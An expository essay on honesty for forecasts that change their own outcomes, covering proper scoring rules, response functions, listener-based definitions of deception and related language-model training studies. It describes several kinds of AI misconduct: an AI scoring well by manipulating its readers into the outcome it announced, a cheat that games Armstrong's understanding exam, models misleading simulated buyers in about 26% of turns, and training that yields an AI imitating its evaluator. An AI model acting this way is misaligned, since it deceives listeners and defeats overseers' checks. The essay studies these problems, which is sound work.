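# Predictive definitions of honesty when the speaker can influence what happens next

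## Honesty, forecasts and how forecasts are scored

A newspaper runs an AI that publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. Some readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so a high probability makes a run more likely and a low one makes it less likely. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to introduce performative forecasts, which change the probability of the event they are about. A high forecast can also make the event less likely. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads policy makers to impose social distancing, which prevents many of the cases.

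Some definitions of honesty are based on a statement's effect on the audience. Under a *predictive definition of honesty*, a statement is honest to the degree that it improves the listener's forecasts. The speaker is whoever makes the statement, person or AI, and the listener is whoever hears it and may act on it. We can test the newspaper's AI by comparing the listener's forecasts with what happens, without having to find out what the AI believes. But the AI can do well on this test either by working out what the depositors are going to do or by getting them to do what it has announced. Both ways leave readers with accurate forecasts, though most people would hesitate to call the second one honesty.

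Some of those depositors may soon be software. In November 2026 Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned that AI agents could notice a bank in trouble and quickly move money out of it on their own, leaving the bank and its regulators less time to react, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs as ECB Flags* (2026). An agent that reads a published forecast and acts on it is also a listener, though Barr was not talking about forecasts.

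### Sincerity, truthfulness and non-deception

The predictive definition competes with older notions of honesty. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) provides the vocabulary for distinguishing them. It was written when GPT-3 was the typical language model, so it is a historical starting point and not a guide to what current systems do.

*Sincerity* is saying what one believes. Evans and colleagues use "honest" only in this sense, so their honest AI system avoids asserting anything it does not believe. If the newspaper's AI believes that a run on the bank has probability 0.3 and prints 0.3, it is sincere, even if it formed that belief by misreading the bank's accounts.

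*Truthfulness* depends on whether a statement is true, whatever the speaker believes. Evans and colleagues imagine a company spokesperson who sincerely passes on a claim that other staff know to be false. The spokesperson's statement is untruthful, and one might well say that the company lied.

*Non-deception* concerns what the listener ends up believing. A speaker can deceive using only true statements. For example, "the bank has paid every withdrawal so far" can be true the day before the cash runs out. Evans and colleagues include avoiding such deception in "broad truthfulness", along with clarity and good calibration, but they decline to base a standard on broad truthfulness because it is too vague to enforce.

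They chose truthfulness, in the narrow sense of not stating falsehoods, largely because sincerity is hard to verify. It was unclear what beliefs, if any, a system like GPT-3 had. A developer who wanted an AI that could lie undetected could build one so opaque that nobody could find its beliefs. They also describe a loophole they call strategic delusion. If training rewards both honesty and some convenient falsehood, a system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood.

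A predictive definition starts from the same complaint about beliefs, but it judges a statement by its effect on someone's forecasts. Evans and colleagues considered judging statements by the damage they do and rejected the idea because an evaluator would have to trace causes well beyond the statement itself. A predictive definition requires some of that tracing.

Truthfulness is also hard to apply to probabilities, because no single outcome can refute a forecast strictly between 0 and 1. If the AI prints 0.3 for the bank run, it has said nothing false whether or not the run happens. An outcome can still make a forecast look better or worse, and over many forecasts we can tell a good forecaster from a bad one. A scoring rule gives each forecast a number based on how well it did given the outcome.

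### The Brier loss and the log score

The *Brier loss* of a forecast is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.3 has a loss of 0.49 if the run happens and 0.09 if it does not.

The *log score* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the same forecast of 0.3 scores about 1.20 if the run happens and 0.36 if it does not. The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. Someone who announces 0.01 and then sees the event happen gets a Brier loss of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, but a log score of 4.6, and the log score has no maximum. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the cross-entropy loss used to train large language models is the log score.

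The Brier loss is named after Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried about forecasters "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. He wanted a scheme that "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". He was concerned with how the score influences the forecaster and did not discuss whether the forecaster might influence the weather.

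### Why the true probability is the best report

Suppose the event has probability q and the forecaster announces p. With probability q the event happens and the loss is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it does not, and the loss is p². The expected Brier loss is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

where the last step adds and subtracts q². The forecaster chooses p, and p appears only in the first term. That term is zero when p = q and positive everywhere else, so announcing q is the best policy and the only best one. If q is the forecaster's belief, the result holds by the forecaster's own lights: sincerity gives the lowest loss the forecaster can expect.

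The first term, (p − q)², is the *error*, the loss added by announcing a probability other than the true one. The second term, q(1 − q), is the *unpredictability*, the loss that remains even when the speaker announces the true probability. It is 0.25 for a fair coin, 0.09 for an event with probability 0.9, and zero for a certain event.

Brier's own example shows the split between unpredictability and error, though he did not write it this way. It rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who said 0.3 every time would have had an average loss of 0.21, all of it from unpredictability. Saying 0.2 every time would have raised the loss to 0.22, and the extra 0.01 is the error, (0.2 − 0.3)². (Brier printed 0.42 and 0.44 because his formula adds the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, which doubles everything.) The ten actual forecasts had a much lower average loss, 0.095 without the doubling.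 That forecaster could partly tell wet occasions from dry ones and move the forecast towards 0 or 1 accordingly, so what counts as unpredictable depends on what the forecaster knows.

Squaring the gap between p and y matters because using the plain gap |p − y| as the loss would reward insincere reports. With q = 0.3, reporting 0.3 would give an average loss of 0.42, while reporting 0 would give only 0.30. A forecaster who cares about the score would therefore round every belief to certainty, which is the sort of habit Brier hoped to discourage.

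### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is *proper* if no report does better in expectation than the true probability, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. The Brier loss and the log score are strictly proper, but the plain gap is not proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, credit the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and trace the general idea back at least to Good in 1952. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the concept, in 1956.

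In a letter to Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled imagining a labour contract that pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed. The contract had to make him reveal his actual subjective probabilities and do as much research as his employer would choose to do, given its cost. McCarthy's solution was to sell the weatherman the business and add a fair side bet on the weather.

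There are a great many proper rules, and a theorem of McCarthy and Savage describes them all for events with finitely many outcomes. (Savage, in 1971, used proper scoring rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability; Gneiting and Raftery later gave a rigorous and more general version of the theorem.) For a yes-or-no event it has a simple picture. Treat the score as a reward, so that higher is better, and draw any convex curve G over the interval from 0 to 1. Announcing p puts the forecaster on the straight line that touches the curve at p, and the expected reward is the height of that line above the true probability q:

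G(p) + G′(p)(q − p).

A tangent to a convex curve never rises above it, so the best the forecaster can do is reach the curve at q, which announcing q achieves. With G(p) = −p(1 − p), the formula gives the negative of the Brier loss.

Each strictly convex curve yields a strictly proper rule. Under all these rules, reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, but how much worse the other reports score depends on the rule. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the rule must still be chosen to suit the purpose.

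The split into error and unpredictability holds for every proper rule. Statisticians call the two parts divergence and entropy. For the log score at q = 0.3, a forecaster who announces 0.2 has an expected penalty of about 0.639, of which 0.611 is unpredictability and 0.028 is error.

### The assumption about influence

All of this assumes that q stays fixed while p varies. McCarthy stated the assumption in his 1956 paper, which Boeken and colleagues quote: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is the person who pays for the forecast. Most work on scoring rules since then has also assumed that the forecast doesn't affect the event. This is a safe assumption for weather, but it fails for the newspaper's AI because its readers can cause a run simply by believing that one will happen.

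To do without the assumption, put a function where the fixed number q used to be. The *response function* f gives the probability f(p) that the event has once the speaker has announced p. For the bank, Oesterheld and colleagues use

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so that a published forecast of 0.5 leads to a run with probability 0.476, and a forecast of 0.8 leads to one with probability 0.821. They chose the curve as an illustration and did not fit it to any data. They also assume that the forecaster knows f and that the principal does not, which is a reasonable way to think about a very capable AI advising people who understand their own reactions less well than it does.

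The *forecast error* is the gap between the announced p and the resulting probability f(p), and the error term in the Brier loss is now the square of this gap. The gap is 0.024 at a forecast of 0.5 and zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Forecasts with no gap are *self-consistent*, meaning they are still correct after publication. The unpredictability term also changes, to f(p)(1 − f(p)). Because p now affects both terms, a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees an accurate report.

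The steeper f is, the more a forecaster can influence events. The *strength of influence*, L, is the largest ratio of a change in f(p) to the change in p that produced it (the Lipschitz constant of f). Moving the bank forecast from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the probability of a run from 0.476 to 0.6, a ratio of 1.24. At the steepest point of the curve the ratio is about 1.245, which is L. For rain, L is zero. When L is between zero and 1, the public reacts to forecasts, but the probability of the event always changes by less than the forecast did. In Boeken and colleagues' stylised version of the Covid-19 example, L is not finite, because policy makers act as soon as the forecast passes one half and the outcome jumps at that point.

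Papers on the subject do not all measure these gaps in the same units. Oesterheld and colleagues treat a yes-or-no forecast as the pair (p, 1 − p) and use the straight-line distance between pairs. Because the probability of "no" changes along with p, a gap of 0.10 in p becomes √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.141. Every binary gap is larger by a factor of √2 on their scale, so an inaccuracy of 0.10 there is only about 0.071 in terms of p. L is a ratio of two such distances, so it is the same on either scale. Their quadratic score for a yes-or-no event is 1 − 2(p − y)², and higher is better, whereas a lower Brier loss is better.

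## Defining honesty by what it does to the listener's forecasts

Suppose a reader of the newspaper wants to know whether the bank lost money last quarter. The quarter is over, so nothing the AI prints can change the answer. The reader thinks a loss is as likely as not. The AI works through the accounts and prints a 0.9 probability of a loss, which is the right probability given those accounts, and the reader believes it. The message improves the reader's forecast, lowering its expected Brier loss by 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09.

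A predictive definition turns this difference into a measure. The honesty of a message m is the listener's expected loss before hearing m, minus the expected loss after hearing it, over a stated set of questions:

H(m) = Σ w(x) · ( E[loss of b(x)] − E[loss of bₘ(x)] ).

The sum runs over the questions x, and the weights w(x) add up to 1. The listener's forecast on question x is b(x) before the message and bₘ(x) after it. The message helped if H(m) is positive and misled if it is negative.

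For a single yes-or-no question with true probability q, scored by the Brier loss, the unpredictability q(1 − q) appears in both terms and cancels. Only the errors are left:

H(m) = (b − q)² − (bₘ − q)².

The cancellation works only if the message leaves q alone, as it must for a quarter that is already over.

*Algorithms of Deception!*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, applies the same idea to deception, which it defines as "communication that systematically results in less accurate predictions". People who accept this idea can still disagree about whether a particular message is honest, because the formula does not specify whose probabilities to use in the expectation, which questions count, what to compare the message with, or how the listener gets from m to bₘ.

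### Whose probabilities

Suppose the AI misreads the accounts and believes that a loss has probability 0.9, while a competent auditor would say 0.2. It prints 0.9, and the reader's forecast moves from 0.5 to 0.9. H is +0.16 if q is the AI's own probability, but 0.09 − 0.49 = −0.40 if q is the auditor's.

Most people would call this an honest mistake. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) describes a study by Coleman and Kay, who wrote eight stories that varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. The four stories that people most often classed as lies were those in which the speaker believed the statement was false.

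Using the AI's own probability would respect this usage, but someone would then have to find out what the AI believes, which the predictive definition was supposed to avoid. Using the listener's probability fails too, because a listener who now accepts 0.9 would calculate the improvement as (b − bₘ)², which is never negative. Anyone successfully deceived would therefore judge the message honest.

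The remaining options are to compare the listener's forecasts with the outcomes themselves, averaged over many messages, or with the judgement of someone better informed than the speaker. Under either standard, an honest mistake counts against the AI, so the result measures reliability as much as honesty. That may not matter to a reader deciding whether to trust the newspaper, but a developer trying to tell an incompetent AI from a dishonest one would need something more.

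### Which questions

A message can improve a listener's forecasts on one question and worsen them on another. *Algorithms of Deception!* gives an example using two short computer programs, Reporter and Audience. Reporter receives a long series of random numbers from 1 to 4 and passes on every 4 but only about a fifth of the rest. Audience uses these reports, all of them true, to estimate how common each number is. The table shows Audience's forecasts, with the added assumption that its initial estimate was that all four numbers were equally common.

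| Number | True frequency | Forecast before | Forecast after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.397 | +0.0519 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.203 | −0.0022 |
| 3 | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.149 | +0.0024 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.252 | −0.0006 |

With equal weights, the selective reports count as honest, with an average improvement of about 0.013, nearly all of it because Audience learns that 1s are common. In the post's next example, Audience is a person whose life's work depends on how many 4s turn up, and she accuses Reporter of lying. If the 4s get all the weight, H is slightly negative, which gives her accusation some support. In another version, Reporter leaves nothing out but records every 1 and every 4 as "one or four". Audience splits these evenly between 1 and 4, and its forecast for 4 rises to 0.281, which is further from the truth than its initial forecast.

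One objection is that nearly any statement will make a listener more confident of something false, and a very capable AI could often predict what. If that is enough for deception, then almost everything such an AI says is deceptive, and the word is useless. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a similar test, under which a signal is misleading if it raises the probability of any false state.

Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, challenge Skyrms's test with a shell game. A ball is under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find nothing, so your probabilities go from ⅓ each to ½, ½ and 0. One of the remaining cups is empty and its probability has gone up, so by Skyrms's test you have been misled, even though you have plainly learned something. Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads if and only if it makes the probabilities as a whole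 less accurate. In the shell game, the squared gaps between your probabilities and the truth add up to 0.67 before you turn over the cup and 0.50 after, so the signal does not mislead.

Except in cases people can judge only on sight, this reply is right as long as someone has fixed the questions and the weights in advance. A speaker who could choose them afterwards could defend almost anything. The choice of score can matter too, although Fallis and Lewis stay neutral between the Brier loss and the log score. Suppose the bank lost money, and a reader gives a probability of 0.09 to a loss, 0.81 to breaking even and 0.10 to a profit. A message truthfully rules out a profit, and the reader's probabilities become 0.10, 0.90 and 0. The log score improves because the reader now gives the truth a higher probability. The Brier loss, which is the sum of the three squared errors, worsens from 1.49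 to 1.62 because the reader is now even more confident that the bank broke even.

### What to compare the message with

The formula compares a message with silence, or more exactly with what the listener thought beforehand. Sobel compares it with the other messages that the speaker could have sent. In his model a sender knows the true state of the world, θ, and sends a message to a receiver. Write μ(· | m) for the receiver's probabilities over the possible states after message m. Then m is *deceptive* if there is another available message n, which does not rule out the truth, such that

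μ(· | m) = p · μ(· | n) + (1 − p) · ρ,

where p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a set of probabilities that gives θ no chance at all. The receiver ends up with the beliefs that n would have produced, diluted with beliefs that exclude the truth.

Suppose again that the bank lost money. A plain summary of the accounts would leave the reader with probabilities of 0.8 for a loss, 0.1 for breaking even and 0.1 for a profit. A vaguer article would leave the reader with 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The article's probabilities are an equal mixture of the summary's probabilities and the probabilities 0, 0.9 and 0.1, so the article is deceptive. The condition is simpler when there are only two possible states, because a message is then deceptive whenever another available message would have made the truth more probable.

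Diluting beliefs in this way always lowers the probability of the truth, so a deceptive message does worse than n on the log score. It need not do worse on the Brier loss, as the ruled-out profit example shows when read in reverse. Sobel also defines a narrower notion, *strong deception*, in which n would have moved the receiver from the beliefs that m produces straight towards certainty in the truth. In that case, n does better on both scores.

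Sobel gives two reasons against using the receiver's earlier beliefs as the baseline. A message could count as deceptive even though the receiver would have believed the same thing whatever the sender said, and in some situations the sender could not avoid deceiving. Under his own definition, a sender with finitely many messages can always avoid deception, and nobody can deceive a receiver who ignores what the sender says. Silence, like any other message, can be deceptive if the sender could have said something more useful.

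The two baselines give different results for partial disclosure. If the AI knows that the bank lost money and says only that the bank did not make a profit, the statement may well leave the reader better informed than before, but Sobel counts it as deceptive if full disclosure was possible. For Fallis and Lewis, deception requires making someone's probabilities worse, and merely failing to make them better informed is keeping them in the dark.

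Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Once the males' responses have adapted to this, a male can infer from the signal that some female is nearby, but the signal doesn't change the odds that she is a mate rather than a predator. Fallis and Lewis accept the awkward conclusion that the signal is sneaky but not deceptive. By Sobel's definition, it is deceptive if the predator has any available signal that would reveal that she is a predator.

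Both baselines have problems when the speaker is an AI. An AI that knows a great deal could nearly always have told the reader more, so comparing its message with the best available one would count most short answers as dishonest. Comparison with silence fails to flag the selective Reporter. One compromise is to compare a message with the best one of the same length. Reporter passes on about a quarter of the numbers it sees, and a random quarter would have given Audience an accurate picture, so this test counts Reporter as dishonest without doing the same for every summary.

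### How the listener reads the message

Suppose the AI again correctly prints 0.9, but this reader is convinced that the newspaper wants to frighten people away from the bank and lowers their forecast from 0.5 to 0.3. H is 0.16 − 0.36 = −0.20, so a true and sincere statement counts as dishonest. If printing 0.1 would have raised the same reader's forecast to 0.8, the lie would have scored +0.15.

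One solution is to specify how the listener should interpret messages. Sobel defines a *credulous* receiver, who takes every message at its literal meaning. Such a receiver always forms beliefs that exclude the truth when told a lie, and accurate beliefs when told the whole truth. Real listeners are often less credulous. When everyone knows that letters of recommendation are exaggerated and discounts them accordingly, the lies in them deceive nobody. The US Federal Trade Commission, whose guidelines Sobel discusses, asks how a consumer acting reasonably would interpret a claim. *Algorithms of Deception!* similarly requires the listener to draw inferences in a way that would lead to more accurate predictions if the reports were honest, which rules out the suspicious reader.

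A listener who adapts perfectly causes the opposite problem. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, another LessWrong post, describes someone who says "dog" while pointing at a dog four times out of five and at a tree the fifth time. If a signal's meaning is just how it changes the listener's probabilities, then "dog" seems to mean "a dog with probability 0.8, otherwise a tree", so the speaker has never lied.

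Whether a simplification helps also depends on how the listener interprets it. An auditor thinks there is a 2% chance of a serious error in last year's accounts and tells a reader, who had put it at 30%, that the accounts are correct. If the reader takes this to mean that an error is very unlikely and settles on 2%, the simplification does no harm. A reader who takes it literally goes to 0%. That is still an improvement under Brier loss, where the expected excess over a 2% forecast falls from 0.0784 to 0.0004, but the expected log loss becomes infinite because the reader has assigned zero probability to something that might be true.

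Using a fixed reader makes the score depend on the message and not on the quirks of whoever hears it, but the actual listener may still come away misinformed. Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *True understanding comes from passing exams*, asked whether an AI should allow for human biases and give people inaccurate information that leaves them with a more accurate impression. He also asked how anyone would measure an accurate impression.

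### Armstrong's exam

Armstrong proposed giving the human an exam. He argued that getting an AI to report something true is not very hard in principle, but that the truth may be useless or misleading. An AI could correctly report that a strategy will reduce cancer but omit that this is because everyone will be dead, or it could report a true relationship between obscure proteins that no layman would understand. Armstrong wanted an AI that gives the human real understanding, and he considered the human's ability to answer new questions a necessary sign of it.

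The AI talks to the human, who then has to answer one question drawn at random from an enormous list. The AI gets a reward if the answer is right. It does not know which question will come up, and the list is too long for anyone to memorise, so its best strategy should be to explain the subject. In practice, the human would be tested only some of the time, without warning, and could use the information on other occasions.

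Many of the questions would be incomprehensible to the human, so Armstrong added a second AI to translate them into terms they can understand. It earns the same reward as the first AI. A translator that knew the answer could reveal it in the translation, so the second AI has only the background information that both AIs started with, not the extra evidence that the first AI received. It also never sees or hears the human.

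The questions also have to be balanced. If most of the answers were "no", the first AI could skip the explanation and tell the human to always say "no". Armstrong therefore selects questions whose answers are close to 50–50 given the shared background information, and includes the negation of every question so that someone who always says "no" gets exactly half right.

The exam is a version of the forecast-improvement formula with right-or-wrong marking, many equally weighted questions, and guessing as the baseline. It doesn't reward well-judged confidence, because the AI gets the same score whether the human is 51% or 99% sure of the right answer.

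A commenter on the post proposed a way to cheat. The first AI compresses its advice into a short string and has the human memorise it with a memory palace, a technique for remembering facts by picturing them as objects in an imagined building. The second AI then translates the question about proteins into something like whether the third object in the palace has a warm colour, so the human answers correctly without understanding anything.

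Armstrong conceded that this could work if the human was able and willing to do it. He thought the trick was brittle because both AIs must know the exact arrangement of the palace, and he suggested making each AI less certain about the other. He also said that nobody knows whether memorised data would beat something like real understanding on a list of a billion questions. As with the newspaper's AI, scoring the listener's answers rewards whatever produces them. Another commenter doubted that there are questions that a machine can generate in bulk and that are incomprehensible at first but can be made clear. The commenter also noted that the exam assumes a separate safeguard against the AI harmfully altering the human's mind.

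### Training a model on its readers' forecasts

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to meet a predictive definition. They call a model *linguistically calibrated* if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. When a reader's forecasts are calibrated, the claims they give a 40% probability, for example, turn out to be true 40% of the time.

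The experiment started with Llama 2 7B, a small open model, and trivia questions from TriviaQA. The model is asked to write a paragraph on the topic of a question it does not see. A reader then uses the paragraph to forecast the answer. The reward is the reader's log score with the sign reversed, so higher is better.

Band and colleagues trained Llama in two stages. First, they sampled many paragraphs from the model on each topic and had a larger model merge them into one, with confidence statements that matched how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the samples named one band and 5% another, the merged paragraph would give roughly those percentages. They fine-tuned Llama on these merged paragraphs to teach it to express doubt. Second, they used reinforcement learning with the reader's log score as the reward. Human readers would have been too slow and expensive, so they used two trained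 models instead, one to pick out the possible answers in the paragraph and one to assign each a probability. A penalty kept the writing model close to its starting point, to limit how far it could exploit flaws in the artificial reader.

The main comparison was with a second version of Llama, trained by reinforcement learning only to get the answers right. The table gives accuracy and *expected calibration error*, the average gap between how confident readers are in their top answer and how often that answer is correct. The readers are simulated in every row except the second.

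| Test | Accuracy, trained to be correct | Accuracy, trained on readers' forecasts | Calibration error, trained to be correct | Calibration error, trained on readers' forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3% | 64.7% | 0.367 | 0.108 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% | 60.1% | 0.404 | 0.116 |
| Jeopardy (quiz show) | 64.1% | 65.7% | 0.359 | 0.088 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 56.1% | 56.9% | 0.439 | 0.213 |
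| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 38.0% | 38.9% | 0.620 | 0.342 |
| Biographies | 39.9% | 46.8% | 0.601 | 0.266 |

Accuracy barely changes on the question sets, while calibration error falls by 45% to 75%. The result with human readers matters most, because the model had trained only on an artificial reader and could have learned habits that work only on that reader. GPT-4, prompted in the ordinary way, was far more accurate on TriviaQA, at 78%, but its readers were worse at judging which answers to trust. Their calibration error was 0.220, about twice that of the trained model's readers.

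There are reasons for caution. A calibration error of 0.342 on biomedical questions is still large. Band and colleagues attribute some of the extra accuracy on biographies to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. The researchers told readers to ignore their prior knowledge, so the results do not cover suspicious or well-informed readers. Many of the confidence statements were plain percentages, which leave little room for misreading.

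### Work since then

Some later projects kept a listener in the training. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had a simulated listener accept or reject a model's answers, then fine-tuned the model on the results so that it would sound confident when it was right and doubtful when it was wrong. Their models became better calibrated for that listener and declined to answer more often.

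*Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) applies the idea to models that judge which of two images people prefer. A frozen copy of the model reads the reasoning without the final answer and assigns a probability p to the correct image. The reward includes half of max(0, p − 0.5), plus a reward for a correct answer. This raised accuracy, but the listener's part of the reward is not a proper score. If one image is correct with probability 0.7, that part is highest when the reasoning makes the listener completely certain of it. Like the plain gap |p − y|, it encourages reasoning that is more convincing than it should be.

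The closest successor to the predictive definition measures deception in conversation. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use *belief misalignment*, the distance between the truth and what the listener believes after each thing the speaker says. In one of their four settings, a model plays a seller who knows the true features of a house and wants a buyer to come to a viewing. Another model plays the buyer, and the measure tracks the buyer's beliefs about features such as the size and the garage.

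Belief misalignment distinguishes informing from misleading, unlike an earlier measure that counted only how much the listener's beliefs moved. It also matched human judgements of deception better than any of the existing measures Abdulhai and colleagues tested. This is some of the best evidence that an effect on the listener is part of what people mean by deception, even if they look to the speaker's beliefs when asked about lies. The models misled their listeners in about 26% of turns without being told to deceive. Training models to reduce belief misalignment cut deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models. However, the listener was designed to be naive and accepted almost everything it heard.

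Much of the other recent work leaves out the listener and scores the model's stated confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) have a model give an answer and a probability that the answer is correct, and add a proper score for the probability to the usual reward for correctness. The motivation, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains, is that a model rewarded only for correct answers has an incentive to guess when it is unsure. *ConfTuner* (2025) adapts the Brier loss to the words a model uses to express confidence, and proves that the loss is lowest when the model always picks the confidence level closest to its true chance of being right.

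Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained models to forecast real-world events, using five proper scoring rules. The model trained on the Brier loss had the best Brier loss, while the one trained on the log score had the best log score and the lowest calibration error. So the choice of rule affects what a model learns even when the model can't influence the events it forecasts.

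These methods are simpler because they don't require simulating a reader. But a paragraph can be misleading even if it ends with a well-calibrated number, and scoring only the number won't detect that.

### Why not ask for the beliefs directly?

The listener-based rewards are attractive mainly because they do not depend on the model's beliefs. Many belief-based definitions also depend on the model's intentions. For example, *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false, and *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) gives a formal definition in terms of causal models.

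*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to train for sincerity. Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* in 2021. The problem is to train an AI to report what it believes, even about things its developers cannot observe. Friedl and colleagues count an answer as honest if the AI considers it the most probable one.

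There is an encouraging result first. If an AI is capable enough and has enough information, its best guesses are always correct, so its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Developers could then reward true answers and hope to get an honest AI. The trouble is that they can reward only what they can check. Suppose they train an AI to say whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer marks every answer without a single mistake. Two different policies earn full marks:

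- The AI answers according to whether the code is correct.
- The AI answers according to what the engineer would say.

They behave differently only when the AI meets code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, and by then training is over. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator would make mistakes anywhere outside the training cases, a training method that does not distinguish between equally capable AIs may produce the one that imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, and the AI can learn their pattern, then every AI that is fully capable at the training task imitates the evaluator.

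The first result rules out a guarantee but does not show how often training goes wrong. Both results concern feedback based only on behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues leave open whether methods that read a model's internal workings could help. They also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world in the same terms, which may make the problem easier than it is in practice.

Training on a predictive definition can run into the same difficulty, since someone still has to know the answers to score the listener. Band and colleagues could use trivia because the answers were already recorded. If a fallible human provides the answer key, a model may learn to persuade its readers of what that human believes.

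People can check a forecast by waiting for the outcome. They can see whether there was a bank run without understanding the bank as well as the AI does. But Band and colleagues also assume that the answer to a question does not depend on the text the model wrote. That assumption holds for trivia but not for a published forecast of a bank run, because the forecast can affect whether the run happens.

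## What counts as a correct forecast when the forecast changes the outcome

Suppose the newspaper's AI works out that the bank has a 20% chance of a run if the paper prints nothing. If it prints 0.2, the probability becomes f(0.2) = 0.158, so a forecast that seems honest is one the AI knows will be wrong once people have read it. If it prints 0.158 instead, the probability becomes 0.129, which is wrong again. The AI has no single belief to report, because what it expects to happen depends on what it prints.

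Oesterheld and colleagues compare the forecast, p, with f(p), the probability the AI assigns to the outcome given that it has made that forecast. The AI is honest if the two are equal, which makes the forecast self-consistent. They define honesty this way so that readers can plan around the forecast, which is possible when the gap between p and f(p) is zero or small. If the gap could be any size, a reader who saw a forecast of 0.2 would learn nothing about the actual risk of a run. They don't think self-consistency is all that matters, and ideally they would want a very capable forecaster not to think about influencing the world at all.

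Boeken and colleagues apply the same condition to the actual probability instead of to the forecaster's beliefs. For them a forecast is correct if it equals the probability that results causally from announcing it. Bad accounts can cause both a high forecast and a run, so f(p) has to be the probability of a run if someone makes the paper print p, not how often runs follow when papers print p. The two versions agree as long as the AI understands its readers. An AI that misjudges them can be honest in the belief-based sense and still be wrong.

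### Can a public forecast be correct at all?

In a 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because a public forecast can make itself false (recounted in Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). One of his examples was Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will try to catch him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier stop. But Moriarty can work that out too, in which case Holmes should go to Dover after all, and the reasoning never ends. A public forecaster seems to be stuck in the same way, because each time the forecaster adjusts the forecast for the public's reaction, the public reacts to the adjustment.

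Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied to this worry in a 1954 paper, as did Herbert Simon in another that year. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) sets out their argument. Grunberg and Modigliani considered a commodity whose price depends on what suppliers expect it to be, while Simon considered election polls that affect the vote. If people's reactions are continuous and the quantities are bounded, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one public forecast will be correct after everyone has reacted to it. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in forecasting social events lies in the private, unpublished forecast.

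For a yes-or-no event, you can see why the theorem holds on a square graph with the announced forecast along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side. The two are equal on the diagonal. The curve f can't start below the diagonal, because no probability is less than 0, and it can't end above it, because no probability is more than 1. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and any forecast where it does is self-consistent. The bank's curve starts at 0.081, above the diagonal, and ends at 0.946, below it. Brouwer's theorem extends this result to any finite number of outcomes.

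A correct public forecast can exist even when the series of adjusted forecasts doesn't converge. If f(p) = 1 − p, a forecaster who starts at 0.3 will move to 0.7, then back to 0.3, and so on forever, although 0.5 would have been correct at the first attempt. The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to mean that the forecaster eventually catches up with the public, and thought a correct forecast was possible provided that the series converged. Grunberg and Modigliani corrected him in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965). The forecaster doesn't need to publish failed forecasts first, but does need to know f well enough to solve f(p) = p.

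### When the response jumps

The argument from the square fails if the curve can jump over the diagonal, as it does in Boeken and colleagues' pandemic example. In that example, policy makers introduce social distancing only if the forecast exceeds one half. A large number of cases always occurs without social distancing and never occurs with it, so f(p) is 1 for any forecast up to one half and 0 for any forecast above it. Every forecast is therefore wrong by at least 0.5. A forecast that makes itself incorrect is called a *self-defeating prophecy*, and some writers say that a forecaster with no correct forecast to give faces the prophet's dilemma.

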